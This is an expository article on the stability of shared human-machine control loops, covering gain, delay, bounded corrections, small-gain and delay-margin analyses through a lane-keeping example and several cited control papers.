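# Human corrections in automated control loops: how gain, delay and impedance decide stability

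## A person and a controller acting on one system

Many machines take commands from a person and an automatic controller at once, an arrangement engineers call shared control. A car with lane-keeping assistance steers towards the middle of its lane while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and a pilot and a flight computer can move the same control surfaces. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) defines shared control as a framework in which human and automated inputs jointly influence one system, so that it benefits from the effectiveness of automation and the adaptability of people. But even when the driver and the steering motor each respond reasonably to a drifting car, their combined corrections can swing it from side to side. Engineers use control theory, the mathematics of self-correcting systems, to model the driver's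 input as a signal with a size, a weight and a delay, and to work out from these whether the car settles.

Lane keeping is a simple example that covers all the terms. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car half a metre to the left. A camera measures the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a motor on the steering column turns the wheel to bring the car back. The driver also pulls on the wheel, either because they feel the drift or because they want to leave more room for a lorry.

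### Feedback and the running equation

The camera and the motor form a feedback loop, because the car's position determines the steering and the steering determines the car's next position. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback systems, defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more connected systems influence each other. A system is a closed loop when its connections form a cycle, and an open loop when that cycle is broken. An open-loop steering system would play back a fixed sequence of wheel movements even if a gust pushed the car off course.

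Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, positive to the left. The simplest equation for the car with its two sources of steering is

dx/dt = −m x + g u_h

The left side is the rate at which the deviation changes. The term −m x is the automation's contribution, which brings the car back faster the further out it is. The stability margin, m, is the rate at which the automation alone removes a deviation. If m is 0.5 per second and the driver does nothing, a deviation of one metre shrinks to 61 centimetres after one second, 37 after two and 14 after four. Control engineers more often use "margin" for the extra gain or delay that a loop tolerates before it fails, but here it means a speed of recovery. The human input, u_h, is a pull on the wheel, and the system multiplies it by the correction weight, g, before acting on it.

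Modelling a real car takes more variables, because its sideways position depends on its heading, and its heading depends on speed, tyres and steering angle. The equation helps show which quantities matter, but it is much less useful for predicting the exact point at which a particular vehicle becomes unstable.

Gain is the size of a response relative to the error that causes it. The automation's gain is m. A driver who pulls back with k newton-metres for every metre of deviation has a gain of k, which the system then multiplies by g. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that negative feedback, which opposes the error, is "not synonymous with stability". Too high a gain or too long a delay can destabilise the loop even when the response is in the right direction.

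Delay is the time between a change in the system and the effect of the correction for it. In *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2024) break it into parts for an operator who controls a machine over a radio link. The measurement takes time to reach the person, the person takes time to respond, and the command takes time to travel back, so each command is based on the machine's state several steps earlier. The driver in the running example has no radio link, but the driver's eyes and muscles still take time, so the driver pulls with −k x(t − τ), where τ is the total delay.

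An input saturates when it reaches its limit and cannot grow further, however large the error becomes. *Physical AI* explains that in controllers that add up past errors, the sum can keep growing while the motor is already at full force, and the stored excess then drives a large overshoot. Designers sometimes impose a limit on purpose. In the steering experiment of *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), the wheel system could produce up to 70 newton-metres, but the experimenters capped the guidance at 5, and the driver could overrule it at any time by pulling harder. Such a cap fixes the automation's authority, the largest effect its input can have. The human's authority in the running equation is g times U, where U is the largest input the person can give, so even a strong driver has almost no authority when g is very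 small.

Impedance, the last of the basic terms, is the force with which a body resists being moved, and engineers describe it by stiffness, damping and inertia. A driver's tight grip resists the motor before the driver decides where to steer, whereas a loose grip gives way. The running equation leaves out this physical contact because it treats u_h only as a command. Proofs about contact rely instead on passivity, a condition on energy. Controller design connects the two descriptions, because a command proportional to the error behaves like a spring, and one proportional to the error's rate of change behaves like a damper. According to *Physical AI*, a robot with a stiff artificial spring holds its position better in free space but generates unsafe forces after an unexpected contact.

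### Setting the target, adding to the command, replacing it

The driver can act on this system at several points, including the target. The deviation x is the car's distance from a desired line, and a driver who tells the car to keep 30 centimetres further right moves that line. This makes x jump by 30 centimetres, and the automation then removes the difference at rate m. The human input u_h stays at zero throughout.

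A driver who pulls on the wheel while the motor is also turning it adds to the command, as in the running equation. Wu and colleagues add the driver's input to the automation's to get a car's acceleration during a lane change. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) built the steering equivalent in a driving simulator at Delft, using haptic shared control, in which driver and motor apply torque to the same wheel at the same time. Robotics often uses a weighted blend instead. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a coefficient that runs from 0, full human control, to 1, full robot control. Unlike plain addition, a blend gives the automation less weight as it gives the person more, so g rises while m falls, which affects stability.

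Some systems go further and replace the automation's command with the person's. The Delft simulator also had a mode called traded control, in which any pull above 0.2 newton-metres cut the automation's authority to zero. The automation's authority returned gradually once the driver's pull had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. During the takeover the −m x term disappears and the equation becomes dx/dt = g u_h, so any recovery has to come from the driver. Other designs keep part of the automation's protection during a takeover. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), an operator who presses a grip button replaces the blended command with their own, but the limits on workspace, speed and force still apply, and an emergency stop suppresses every command, including the operator's.

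*Physical AI* notes that adding a person's commands to a controller's can produce an action neither party intended. For example, if a driver swerves left around an obstacle and the automation swerves right, the combined command steers toward the obstacle. Replacing one party's command with the other's avoids this, but Wu and colleagues name frequent transfers of authority as its main drawback. Switching between two modes can also make a system unstable, even if each mode is stable on its own.

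### When the person closes a second loop

A person in any of these roles may or may not be part of the feedback. Suppose the driver pulls the wheel steadily left without looking at the road. The input u_h is then constant and does not depend on x. If two identical cars are under this same pull and one starts a metre further left, the gap between them closes at rate m, as it would with nobody touching the wheel. The pull changes where the car ends up but not how quickly it recovers.

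If the driver now watches the lane and steers back in proportion to the deviation, with no delay, then u_h = −k x and the equation becomes dx/dt = −(m + g k) x. With m at 0.5 per second and g k at 0.3 per second, deviations decay at 0.8 per second instead of 0.5. The driver changes the recovery rate because the steering input now depends on what the car does, and this dependence is the second loop. A driver who responds in the wrong direction subtracts from m, which lowers the recovery rate.

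The same test applies to a person who only sets targets. A driver who lowers the cruising speed each time the car feels unsteady closes a slow loop, but one who sets the speed before the journey and leaves it there does not. Pang and colleagues classify human roles by comparing how long the human and machine loops take. They call the arrangement supervisory control when the human loop takes far longer, shared control when the two take about the same time, and human-in-the-loop control when the machine loop takes longer. Other writers use these names more loosely. The loop can also fail to close. In Pang and colleagues' model, the human input is zero at any moment when the radio link loses the operator's command. The loop is also open, or nearly so, when a driver looks at a phone with both hands on the wheel.

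### Three limits that share the word "bounded"

Engineers often describe a human correction as bounded, and the word covers three different assumptions.

A limit on the person's input can apply to its size, so that the input never exceeds U, whatever the error. A driver limited to 3 newton-metres may apply that much torque whether the car is centred or half off the road, but never more. The limit can also be proportional to the error, so that the input never exceeds k times the deviation. This driver applies no torque when the car is centred, but the torque has no fixed maximum, since twice the deviation permits twice the torque. Finally, the limit can apply to how fast the input changes. The torque can then reach any size given time, but it also takes time to remove, so a driver who has been steering right to correct a drift to the left may still be steering right after the car has crossed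 the centre.

Muscles limit the size and speed of a person's corrections. The assumption that those corrections are proportional to the error rests on the person's judgement, not on any physical limit, and a startled driver can easily violate it.

The three assumptions lead to different theorems, and it is easy to assume one while claiming a result that depends on another. Meesala (2025), in *SCI*, describes a software layer that adjusts a machine-learning model until its explanations reach a target level of clarity, partly by using corrections from human experts. The setup closely resembles the running equation, with an error that the system removes at some rate, a human signal of size at most U, and a weight on that signal. A "trust region" caps how far the model's parameters may move in one update, but it does not limit how abruptly the expert's signal may change. Meesala assumes only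 that the expert's signal is limited in size, yet the claim that the error keeps shrinking towards zero requires a signal that fades as the error does.

### Where the framing comes from

McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, trace the first measurements of a person as a component in a feedback loop to Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer who studied gunners in England during the Second World War. The gunners steered a power-driven gun by hand, and Tustin wanted to know how their movements related to their aiming error. If the relation was roughly linear, so that doubling the error doubled the response, the existing mathematics of automatic gun drives would also apply to the gunner. Researchers at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and at Aberdeen Proving Ground did similar work independently of Tustin, and after the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for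 comparable studies of pilots.

In an early report quoted by McRuer and Krendel, Crowley and Skan thought a mathematical treatment almost impossible because a pilot changes methods from one aircraft to the next, and the possible laws were "too numerous for a general analysis". Later researchers built pilot models to explain this adaptation. According to McRuer and Krendel, the pilot closes loops around an aircraft that could not do the task by itself and adjusts their own responses to make up for its deficiencies, which increases their workload and reduces their capacity to deal with surprises.

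Impedance came to this field from robotics. Neville Hogan's 1985 paper on impedance control dealt with machines that touch things, where controlling position alone works poorly because a robot hand can reach exactly the right place and crush the object there. Hogan proposed controlling the relation between movement and force. Recent machine-learning work borrows from both control theory and robotics. Meesala takes the limited, weighted human signal from control theory and cites Hogan for the intuition that well-chosen impedance and gain steady a team of human and machine. Gain carries over fairly directly, but impedance is closer to a metaphor, since an expert who corrects a model's explanation feels no force in return.

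### Stability, performance and safety

Pang and colleagues call a system stable when its state settles and stays within limits. For FBSwiki, a system is stable when bounded disturbances give bounded errors. By either definition, deviations in a stable system die out or at least stay bounded instead of growing. FBSwiki lists good behaviour, such as quick response and resistance to disturbance, as a separate requirement.

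In the running example, the car is stable with m at 0.05 per second, but at 50 kilometres an hour it travels about 280 metres before a deviation falls to 37 per cent of its starting value. Even with m at 0.5, the driver's heavy hand keeps the car off centre. If the pull alone would move the car sideways at 0.2 metres per second, the car settles 40 centimetres off centre and stays there until the pull stops. A steady crosswind has the same effect. A controller that responds only to the present error cannot remove such an offset, so designers add a term that accumulates the error over time.

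Safety is a separate matter because it concerns where the system may go on the way to its target. *Physical AI* gives the example of a stable robot that passes through an obstacle before reaching its goal. In every automated trial in the Delft simulator, the car was similarly made to follow a recorded path that cut across a motorcyclist. It gave no warning, as though the automation had failed to detect the rider. The steering could follow this path very accurately, with x close to zero right up to the collision, while a driver who swerved to save the motorcyclist made x larger. Under haptic shared control the automation then pulled back towards the path, whereas under traded control it released the steering.

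Meesala acknowledges that software can have the same weakness. Without outside feedback, the loop can "stabilize to the wrong equilibrium", where the measured error is near zero but the explanation is still wrong. As a safeguard, Meesala proposes also measuring how well the explanation agrees with established knowledge of the field. If that score stays low while the main error is near zero, the system reverts to an earlier version and prompts a person for a correction.

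## Proofs about corrections of limited size or gain

The running equation, dx/dt = −m x + g u_h, shows why Meesala's limit on the size of the human signal cannot by itself guarantee that the error vanishes. Suppose the automation is stable, so that m is positive. The driver reacts without delay and can pull with at most U newton-metres in either direction. The deviation at time t then obeys

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−mt) |x(0)| + (gU/m)(1 − e^(−mt))

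The first term is what remains of the starting deviation, and the second is the most the driver's pulling can have added since. The first shrinks towards zero as the second rises towards gU/m, so the car ends up within gU/m of the centre whatever the driver does.

Suppose each newton-metre on the wheel moves the car sideways at 0.05 metres per second (the weight g), and the driver can apply at most 3 newton-metres (the limit U). The driver's authority, gU, is then 0.15 metres per second. With m at 0.5 per second, the car ends up no more than 30 centimetres off centre, and doubling the weight doubles this to 60 centimetres. The car never diverges, because gU/m is finite for every g. However, the deviation may not vanish if g is above zero, since a driver who leans on the wheel with full force holds the car exactly gU/m from the centre. Even a driver who pulls away from the centre at every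 moment ends up no further out. If the driver's input fades to zero, so does the deviation.

Control theorists call this behaviour input-to-state stability. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced the concept in 1989, in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, and later work such as *Input-to-State Stability of time-varying infinite-dimensional control systems* (2024) applies it to systems with infinitely many state variables. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, defines it by an inequality of the same shape as the one above:

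|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + the largest value of γ(|u|) up to time t

Here β falls to zero as time passes, and γ is zero for zero input and grows with the size of the input. The inequality must hold for every starting point and every input. In the running equation, β is e^(−mt) |x(0)| and γ multiplies the size of the input by g/m.

Every linear system that is stable without input has this property, but a nonlinear system may lack it. Sontag gives the example dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u, in which the weight on the input grows with the square of the deviation x. Without input, every deviation dies out. With a constant input of 1, a deviation that starts at zero reaches infinity in less than two and a half seconds. The deviation can also grow without bound when the input fades to zero. If u = 1/√(2t + 2), a deviation that starts at √2 grows as √(2t + 2), so after 49 seconds the input has fallen to 0.1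 and the deviation has reached 10. Designers can create such a system by accident if they cancel a machine's nonlinearity with feedback and then add a new input. In Sontag's example, a slightly different feedback law leaves a term −x³ in the equation, which outgrows the input's effect at large deviations.

A second example, dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u, bears directly on shared control. Its restoring term can never exceed π/2, so a constant input of π/2 pushes the state outward forever. A steering motor with a torque limit behaves similarly. If the motor can move the car back at no more than M metres per second and the driver's authority gU is larger than M, the driver can steer the car off the road. The claim that no weight causes divergence therefore holds only while the automation can still increase its response. The experimenters who capped their steering motor's guidance at 5 newton-metres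 deliberately gave up this protection. The arctangent system does keep a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability, which bounds the deviation by the input's total over time, so a moderate pull that never ends can do more harm than a short, hard one.

### Corrections that grow with the error

Now let the driver's pull grow with the deviation. It never exceeds k newton-metres for each metre, but it has no fixed maximum and may go in either direction. Multiplying the running equation by x gives

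x dx/dt = −m x² + g x u_h ≤ −(m − g k) x²

The left side is half the rate at which x² changes. If g k is smaller than m, every deviation shrinks to zero at a rate of at least m − g k. If g k is larger than m, a driver who pulls the wrong way with full gain makes the deviation grow at the rate g k − m. The weight g therefore has a threshold, m/k, which it did not have when the driver's pull had a fixed maximum.

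If m is still 0.5 per second and the driver pulls with up to 6 newton-metres per metre of deviation, the threshold weight is about 0.083 metres per second for each newton-metre. If the driver always pulls the wrong way, deviations still shrink at 0.2 per second or faster at a weight of 0.05, but they double every seven seconds at a weight of 0.1.

Real drivers have both a limited gain and a limited strength. If this driver can pull with no more than 3 newton-metres, the pull reaches its limit at a deviation of half a metre. At a weight of 0.1, the deviation stops growing at 60 centimetres, which is again equal to gU/m. With a weight above the threshold, the car is no longer guaranteed to return to the centre, but it still stays within a fixed distance of it.

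Dividing g k < m by m gives (g/m) × k < 1, which is the small-gain condition for this loop. Here g/m is the gain of the car and its automation from the driver's pull to the resulting deviation, and k is the driver's gain from deviation to pull. Each trip round the loop multiplies a signal by at most the product of these two gains. If the product is one half, a disturbance of size 1 returns as at most 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the total never exceeds 2. If the product is one or more, the sum has no such limit.

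The same reasoning works for far more complicated systems, as long as each half of the loop has a finite gain. *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy* (Zhang and Tron, 2024) applies it to a person flying a small drone with a joystick that pushes back. The person responds to the joystick's force, the controller computes a new force from the person's command, and the loop can oscillate. In the theorem, the size of a signal is its L2 norm, the square root of the integral of its squared magnitude over time. The loop is stable if the product of the person's gain and the robot's gain in this norm is less than one.

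A designer cannot set the person's gain, so Zhang and Tron limit the robot's. Their controller caps the force on the joystick at each moment, based on the velocity the person has commanded and how fast the drone's kinetic energy is changing. It also keeps a reserve that fills when the force stays below the cap, and it can use this reserve later for a stronger push. They first tested the cap with a simulated operator that behaved like a spring and damper. The force and commanded velocity kept oscillating until the cap was added, after which the oscillations decayed exponentially. A real user then flew a simulated drone twice among the same obstacles. The oscillations in force and velocity almost disappeared when the cap was on, though two flights by one user are more an illustration than a test.

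The proof requires a numerical value for the person's gain, but Zhang and Tron assume only that it is finite, and they leave out delay. When the cap conflicts with avoiding a collision, their controller enforces the collision constraint and sets the force to zero, which preserves the gain limit only if such conflicts do not last.

The small-gain condition is conservative because it does not account for the direction of the correction. A driver who always steers back towards the centre adds g k to the recovery rate, so without delay the loop is stable at any weight. The condition still limits the weight because it must also cover a driver who steers the wrong way, which even a careful driver sometimes does when reacting late.

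### When the automation makes things worse

Suppose a fault reverses the steering motor, so that it turns the car away from the centre instead of towards it. Deviations then grow by themselves at some rate a, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = a x + g u_h

The driver's best response is to pull towards the centre with full force. When the car is left of the centre, the deviation x then changes at the rate a x − gU, which is negative only if x is smaller than gU/a. The driver can therefore bring the car back to the centre if and only if the deviation is below gU/a.

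If a is 0.5 per second and the driver's authority is 1 metre per second, the limit is 2 metres. A driver who applies full force one metre from the centre returns the car to the centre in 1.4 seconds. From 1.9 metres, full force takes six seconds because the motor cancels almost all of it at first. From 2.1 metres, the car is 4 metres out after six seconds, even though the driver has applied full force towards the centre throughout. A crosswind that pushes the car outward at 0.4 metres per second offsets part of the driver's authority and lowers the limit to 1.2 metres.

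Sontag calls a system asymptotically controllable if, from every starting point, some input can bring it back, and the definition allows stronger inputs for more distant starts. Here the driver's strength is capped, so however skilled the driver is, no control strategy, human or automatic, can recover the car from beyond gU/a with the driver's authority alone. Within that limit, the driver doesn't always need full force. A pull proportional to the deviation is enough if g k is larger than a, which sets a minimum weight of a/k. For the driver with a gain of 6 newton-metres per metre, this minimum is 0.083. The maximum weight in the example with stable automation was also 0.083, because a and m happen to have the same size in the two examples.

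When the automation is unstable, the danger is that the driver has too little authority. Halving the driver's weight halves the distance from which the driver can recover, from 2 metres to 1, whereas with stable automation it halved the worst offset the driver could cause. A designer who lowers the driver's weight as a precaution is therefore relying on the automation to work.

Switching the automation off, as traded control does during a takeover, puts the car between these two cases. A driver with any authority above zero can then bring the car back from any distance, but perhaps not soon enough. At 0.15 metres per second, correcting a 2-metre deviation takes about 13 seconds.

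### Letting the person choose from a set

Lowering the weight makes helpful corrections smaller along with harmful ones. Inoue and Gupta (2018), in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, limit the person differently. Their method is meant for systems such as power grids, where an operator asks many people to adjust their consumption without knowing what each of them wants. The controller computes a command v and lets the person choose any command from a set that includes v. In the simplest version, the person may depart from v by up to γ times v in either direction. If γ is 0.2 and v is a torque of 2 newton-metres, the person may choose any torque from 1.6 to 2.4 newton-metres.

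Stability for every choice comes from a model of the machine inside the controller. Let the machine turn a command u into an output P(u), let w be an outside disturbance, so that the measured output is y = P(u) + w, and let r be the target. The controller feeds the person's actual choice into its model, predicts the effect and removes it from the measurement:

v = K(r − y + P(u)) = K(r − w)

K is the rule that turns what is left into a new suggestion. The person's choice u has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the person's earlier choices don't affect the controller's next suggestion. This removes the second loop, through which human choices could build on one another.

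By Theorem 1, the whole system is stable for all decisions the person makes if the machine and the rule K are each stable, meaning that inputs with a finite L2 norm give outputs with a finite L2 norm. This follows almost at once because the signal passes from the disturbance to the suggestion, then to the person's choice and on to the machine, without returning to the start. Inoue and Gupta assume that the person decides quickly compared with the machine's response, so the choice itself adds no dynamics.

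The argument depends on the sets in their examples scaling with v. As the disturbance fades, so does the suggestion, and the person's freedom shrinks with it. If the set had a fixed width, the person could keep pulling after the disturbance had gone, and the deviation would only stay bounded, as it does for a driver of limited strength.

The controller can also leave a lasting error, because it ignores the person's earlier choices and never corrects them. If a crosswind alone would hold the car 40 centimetres off centre and the driver always applies 10 per cent less than the suggested correction, the car stays 4 centimetres off centre. Inoue and Gupta therefore choose γ from the largest lasting error that the operator can accept. In a numerical experiment with a machine of three state variables, they allowed a lasting error of 0.2 after a unit disturbance, which gave a γ of about 0.085. An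 optimisation routine with a private cost function stood in for the person. Its cost was lower than with a controller that left no choice, and fell further when the controller learned from past choices in which direction to widen the set.

The theorem fails for an unstable machine. The controller's feedback excludes the person's departures, so a departure would pass into the machine and grow uncorrected. The theorem therefore does not cover the situation in which the reversed motor needed the driver.

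The model must also be exact. Suppose the real machine differs from the model by an error D, so that the controller subtracts slightly the wrong prediction. The suggestion becomes v = K(r − w − D(u)), and the person's choice is back in the loop. Since the chosen command is at most 1 + γ times as large as the suggestion, the small-gain condition for this loop is

(gain of K and D in series) × (1 + γ) < 1

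If the model is perfect, the left side is zero and γ can take any value, but otherwise the size of the set affects stability as well as accuracy.

In the running example, suppose the lane-keeping system removes deviations at 0.3 per second, but the controller's model uses a rate of 0.5. Let K be 0.5, which would exactly cancel a steady crosswind if the model were right. A steady command of one metre per second then moves the car 3.3 metres instead of the predicted 2. The error D has a gain of 1.33 and the series gain is 0.67, so the condition guarantees stability only if γ is below 0.5. If the true rate is 0.25, the series gain reaches one, and the condition no longer guarantees stability even for a driver who follows every suggestion exactly. The limit of 0.5 is cautious, like other small-gain limits. A driver can make this loop unstable once γ exceeds 2.5, by always steering against the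 suggestion at more than 1.5 times its strength. For γ between 0.5 and 2.5, the condition does not determine whether the loop is stable.

### Overriding the person near a limit

Some control systems follow the person's commands most of the time and intervene only when the machine approaches a limit. A reference governor does this for automatic controllers. It predicts where the machine is heading and, if the machine would exceed a limit, gives the controller a milder target. A governor can't change a human operator's target this way, because that target is in the operator's head. Kalabić and Di Cairano (2018), in *Inner-Loop Reference Governor Design with an Application to Human-in-the-Loop Control*, therefore use a software model of the operator. The governor gives the model a milder target, and the machine follows the model's commands instead of the person's.

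Kalabić and Di Cairano model the driver of a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, as a controller with three gains. The gains multiply the present error, the accumulated error and the speed of the road wheels. If the wheels stop short of the angle that the driver wants, the error keeps accumulating, so the simulated driver pulls harder and harder and the driver's state drifts away from the copy's without limit. Kalabić and Di Cairano add a term that keeps drawing the copy towards the driver at a rate λ. This gives the driver some authority and keeps the whole loop stable, but the governor can no longer enforce every limit.

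In simulation, the driver asked for a wheel angle of 0.45 radians while the governor's target stayed at zero. The wheels eventually reached the driver's angle for every λ above zero, and did so sooner when λ was larger, so the governor could delay this driver but not permanently overrule them. In a second run, with λ at 1 and limits on wheel angle, speed and acceleration, the wheels took about four seconds to settle. The driver's torque peaked at about twice its usual value, and the wheels slightly exceeded some limits because the governor had to estimate the driver's internal state.

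The stability guarantee covers a driver whose gains are constant and unknown but within a known range, which is 100 to 200 for the accumulated-error gain. The governor also requires the driver's desired wheel angle. Constant gains are a doubtful assumption for people, since the pilots McRuer and Krendel describe adjust their responses to suit the aircraft.

Yang, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration*, assume much less about the person's behavior. Their robot arm receives a weighted sum of human and automatic torque, and they treat the human torque as an unknown disturbance with a known maximum. They measure safety with a function h that is positive when the arm is clear of an obstacle and zero at the minimum permitted distance. At every step, the controller searches for the smallest change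 to its planned command that would keep h from falling below zero, even if the person pushed with maximum torque in the worst direction.

In the running equation, the corresponding task is to keep the car within L metres of the centre. At that distance the automation pulls the car back at mL and the driver can push it outward at up to gU, so the car stays within L if mL is at least gU. If gU is 0.15 metres per second and m is 0.5 per second, the car stays within 30 centimetres of the centre. To keep it within 20 centimetres, the automation must add at least 0.05 metres per second of correction near the edge, and must be strong enough to do so.

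In Theorem 1, Yang and colleagues state that an arm that starts in the safe set never leaves it if the person's torque stays below the assumed maximum, the controller can find a command that satisfies all the constraints, and the controller does not relax any of the physical ones. The controller may relax a constraint, at a penalty, when it finds no command that satisfies them all, and the theorem does not cover those moments. It also does not cover a startled person who pushes harder than the maximum, although Yang and colleagues argue that the design's safety margins offer some protection.

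The arm keeps a wider margin from obstacles and follows its path less closely when the controller assumes a stronger person. In simulations of a two-joint arm, Yang and colleagues raised the assumed maximum human input from 0.2 to 1.5 newton-metres, and the typical tracking error rose from 1.27 to 2.43, with no safety violation in any run. The margin is the same whether the person pushes the arm towards the obstacle or away from it, because the calculation treats every human input as potentially harmful.

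The framework's stability claims are less well supported than its safety claim. Theorem 2 states that all signals stay bounded, and Theorem 3 that the tracking error ends up within a fixed radius. The proof first shows that velocity errors lose energy. It then replaces the velocity error with the total error, which includes position, but the inequality used for this step goes in the wrong direction. An arm standing still in the wrong place has a position error but no velocity error, so the proof does not show that its error shrinks. Theorem 3 relies on the same step. The usual repair is to add to the energy function a term that links position and velocity errors. This would probably work here, but the published proof does not include it.

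## Proofs about late corrections

In the equations above, the driver reacts at once. Now let the driver's pull respond to where the car was a delay τ earlier, and let b be the total gain of the correction, g times k. For a driver who always steers back towards the centre, in proportion to the deviation, the running equation becomes

dx/dt = −m x(t) − b x(t − τ)

Without a delay, a larger b always helps. With a delay, a large b can make the car swing wider and wider.

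Suppose the car has drifted left and the driver is pulling right. When the car crosses the centre, the driver is still responding to the leftward drift of a second ago and keeps pulling right. For that second the driver steers the car away from the centre while the automation steers it back. Then the driver notices, pulls left, and overshoots on the other side. Each pull is correct for the position the driver saw but takes effect after the car has left that position.

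### How much delay the loop tolerates

If b is no larger than m, the loop is stable for every delay. Suppose the car has never been more than one metre from the centre. At one metre, the automation pulls it back at m metres per second. The driver's late pull responds to an earlier deviation of at most one metre, so it can push the car outward at no more than b metres per second. The car therefore cannot get past one metre, and a slightly longer argument shows that the deviation shrinks to zero.

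This is almost exactly the small-gain condition, g k < m. That condition is stricter than necessary for a driver who always steers the right way without delay, but it can hardly be loosened for a driver whose delay could be anything, because any b above m makes the loop unstable at some delay.

To find that delay, start from a loop that is stable with no delay and lengthen the delay gradually. As Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues (2018), in *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, note, such a loop can become unstable only by passing through a steady oscillation, which neither grows nor shrinks. Let the car swing in this way at ω radians per second. At the outermost point of a swing its sideways speed is zero, so the driver's late pull must exactly cancel the automation's:

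b cos(ωτ) = −m

As the car crosses the centre the automation does nothing, so the driver's late pull accounts for all of the car's sideways speed:

b sin(ωτ) = ω

Squaring and adding the two equations gives ω² = b² − m², and the first equation gives ωτ = arccos(−m/b). The critical delay is therefore

τ_c = arccos(−m/b) / √(b² − m²)

with the angle in radians. The loop is stable for shorter delays and unstable for longer ones.

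With m at 1 per second, a driver with b = 2 can be up to 1.21 seconds late. At exactly that delay, the car swings from side to side every 3.6 seconds. If the delay is 1.5 seconds, each swing is about a third wider than the one before. A driver with b = 5 can be only 0.36 seconds late, and one with b = 1.1 can be 5.9 seconds late.

Exceeding the threshold slightly is therefore not very dangerous. With m at 0.5 per second, the driver who pulls with 6 newton-metres per metre crosses the threshold at a weight of 0.083. At a weight of 0.1, this driver would destabilise the car only by reacting 7.7 seconds late, far later than any attentive driver would. At a weight of 0.5, a delay of 0.59 seconds is enough to do so.

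The automation also lets the driver react later without making the car unstable. If it switches off, m is zero and the critical delay becomes π/(2b), so every gain is unstable at some delay. For b = 2 the limit drops from 1.21 to 0.79 seconds. This is a further risk of traded control, because a driver who reacts one second late can keep the car stable while sharing the wheel but, with the same gain and delay, make it oscillate after taking over.

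### Late corrections from a driver of limited strength

When the automation is stable, a limit on the driver's strength stops the swings from growing forever. Suppose m is 0.5 per second, the weight is 0.05, and a tense driver reaches their maximum torque of 3 newton-metres at a deviation of only 5 centimetres. The total gain b is then 3 per second, and the critical delay is 0.59 seconds.

If the driver is one second late, small deviations grow. Large deviations shrink because the driver is already pulling with full force, so the pull is smaller relative to the error. This works like a lower gain, which tolerates a longer delay. The car settles into a steady oscillation of intermediate size, with a full swing roughly every three and a half seconds.

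The size of the oscillation has a simple limit. At the outermost point, the driver must still be pushing outward, in response to a position on the other side of the centre. The car must therefore have crossed the centre less than τ seconds ago. In that time, the driver's authority gU can push it no further than

(gU/m)(1 − e^(−mτ))

For this driver the limit is 12 centimetres on either side, compared with the earlier limit of 30 centimetres for a driver who might pull in any direction at any time. The car wobbles as long as the driver keeps correcting, but it doesn't leave the lane.

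Around an unstable system, delay costs much more. With the reversed motor, deviations grew at 0.5 per second, and a driver with an authority of 1 metre per second could recover from anything under 2 metres. If the driver is one second late, the deviation grows by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, before the first pull takes effect. The deviation must still be under 2 metres at that point, so the driver can recover only from starting deviations below

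(gU/a) e^(−aτ) = 1.21 metres

From 1 metre, full force returns the car to the centre 4.5 seconds after the deviation appears, instead of 1.4 seconds. From 1.3 metres, the car is already 2.14 metres from the centre when the first pull arrives, and no amount of skill can bring it back.

To recover from close to 1.21 metres, the driver also has to predict when the car will reach the centre and decide to let go beforehand, because the pull continues for a second after that decision. A driver who only pulls in proportion to the deviation they saw still needs a gain b above 0.5 per second to outweigh the motor, but with a one-second delay b must also stay below about 1.27. For the driver who pulls with 6 newton-metres per metre, the weight must therefore be between 0.083 and 0.21. The range narrows as the delay grows and disappears when the delay reaches 1/a, here two seconds. Beyond that, no proportional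 response works, even if the driver has unlimited strength.

### A person around an adaptive controller

The automation so far has had a fixed recovery rate. Adaptive controllers change their own gains during operation, so that an aircraft, for example, still responds properly after damage. In model reference adaptive control, a common type, the controller uses a reference model to simulate how a healthy machine would respond to each command, and adjusts its gains until the real machine behaves like the model. The standard proof shows that, for bounded commands, the difference between the machine's response and the model's shrinks to zero.

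Yucelen and colleagues analyse a control loop in which a pilot compares the aircraft's attitude with the desired one and issues a command after a reaction delay. The adaptive controller's proof guarantees that the gap between the aircraft and the reference model stays bounded whatever the pilot does. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (Eraslan and Yildiz, 2020) points out that the reference model itself may not stay bounded, because the pilot's commands can drive it without limit. If late corrections make the commands swing wider and wider, the reference model follows the commands and the aircraft follows the reference model, so the aircraft goes out of control even though the guarantee still holds.

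The same thing happens in the running example if the driver adjusts the target instead of pulling the wheel. Suppose the car moves towards its target line at rate m, and the driver sets the target κ metres to the right for each metre the car was to the left a moment ago. This gives the delay equation again, with b = κm. The automation tracks its target reliably at any κ, but the whole loop is stable for every delay only if κ is at most 1. With κ at 2 and m at 1 per second, the car becomes unstable once the driver is more than 1.21 seconds late.

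Yucelen and colleagues prove a similar limit on the pilot's gain. The loop can be stable at every delay only if the pilot's steady gain is below 1, whatever gains the inner controller uses. But staying below this limit makes the aircraft less accurate. In their model, the pilot's steady command is the gain times the remaining error, so the aircraft settles halfway to the desired attitude with a gain of 1 and 80 per cent of the way with a gain of 4.

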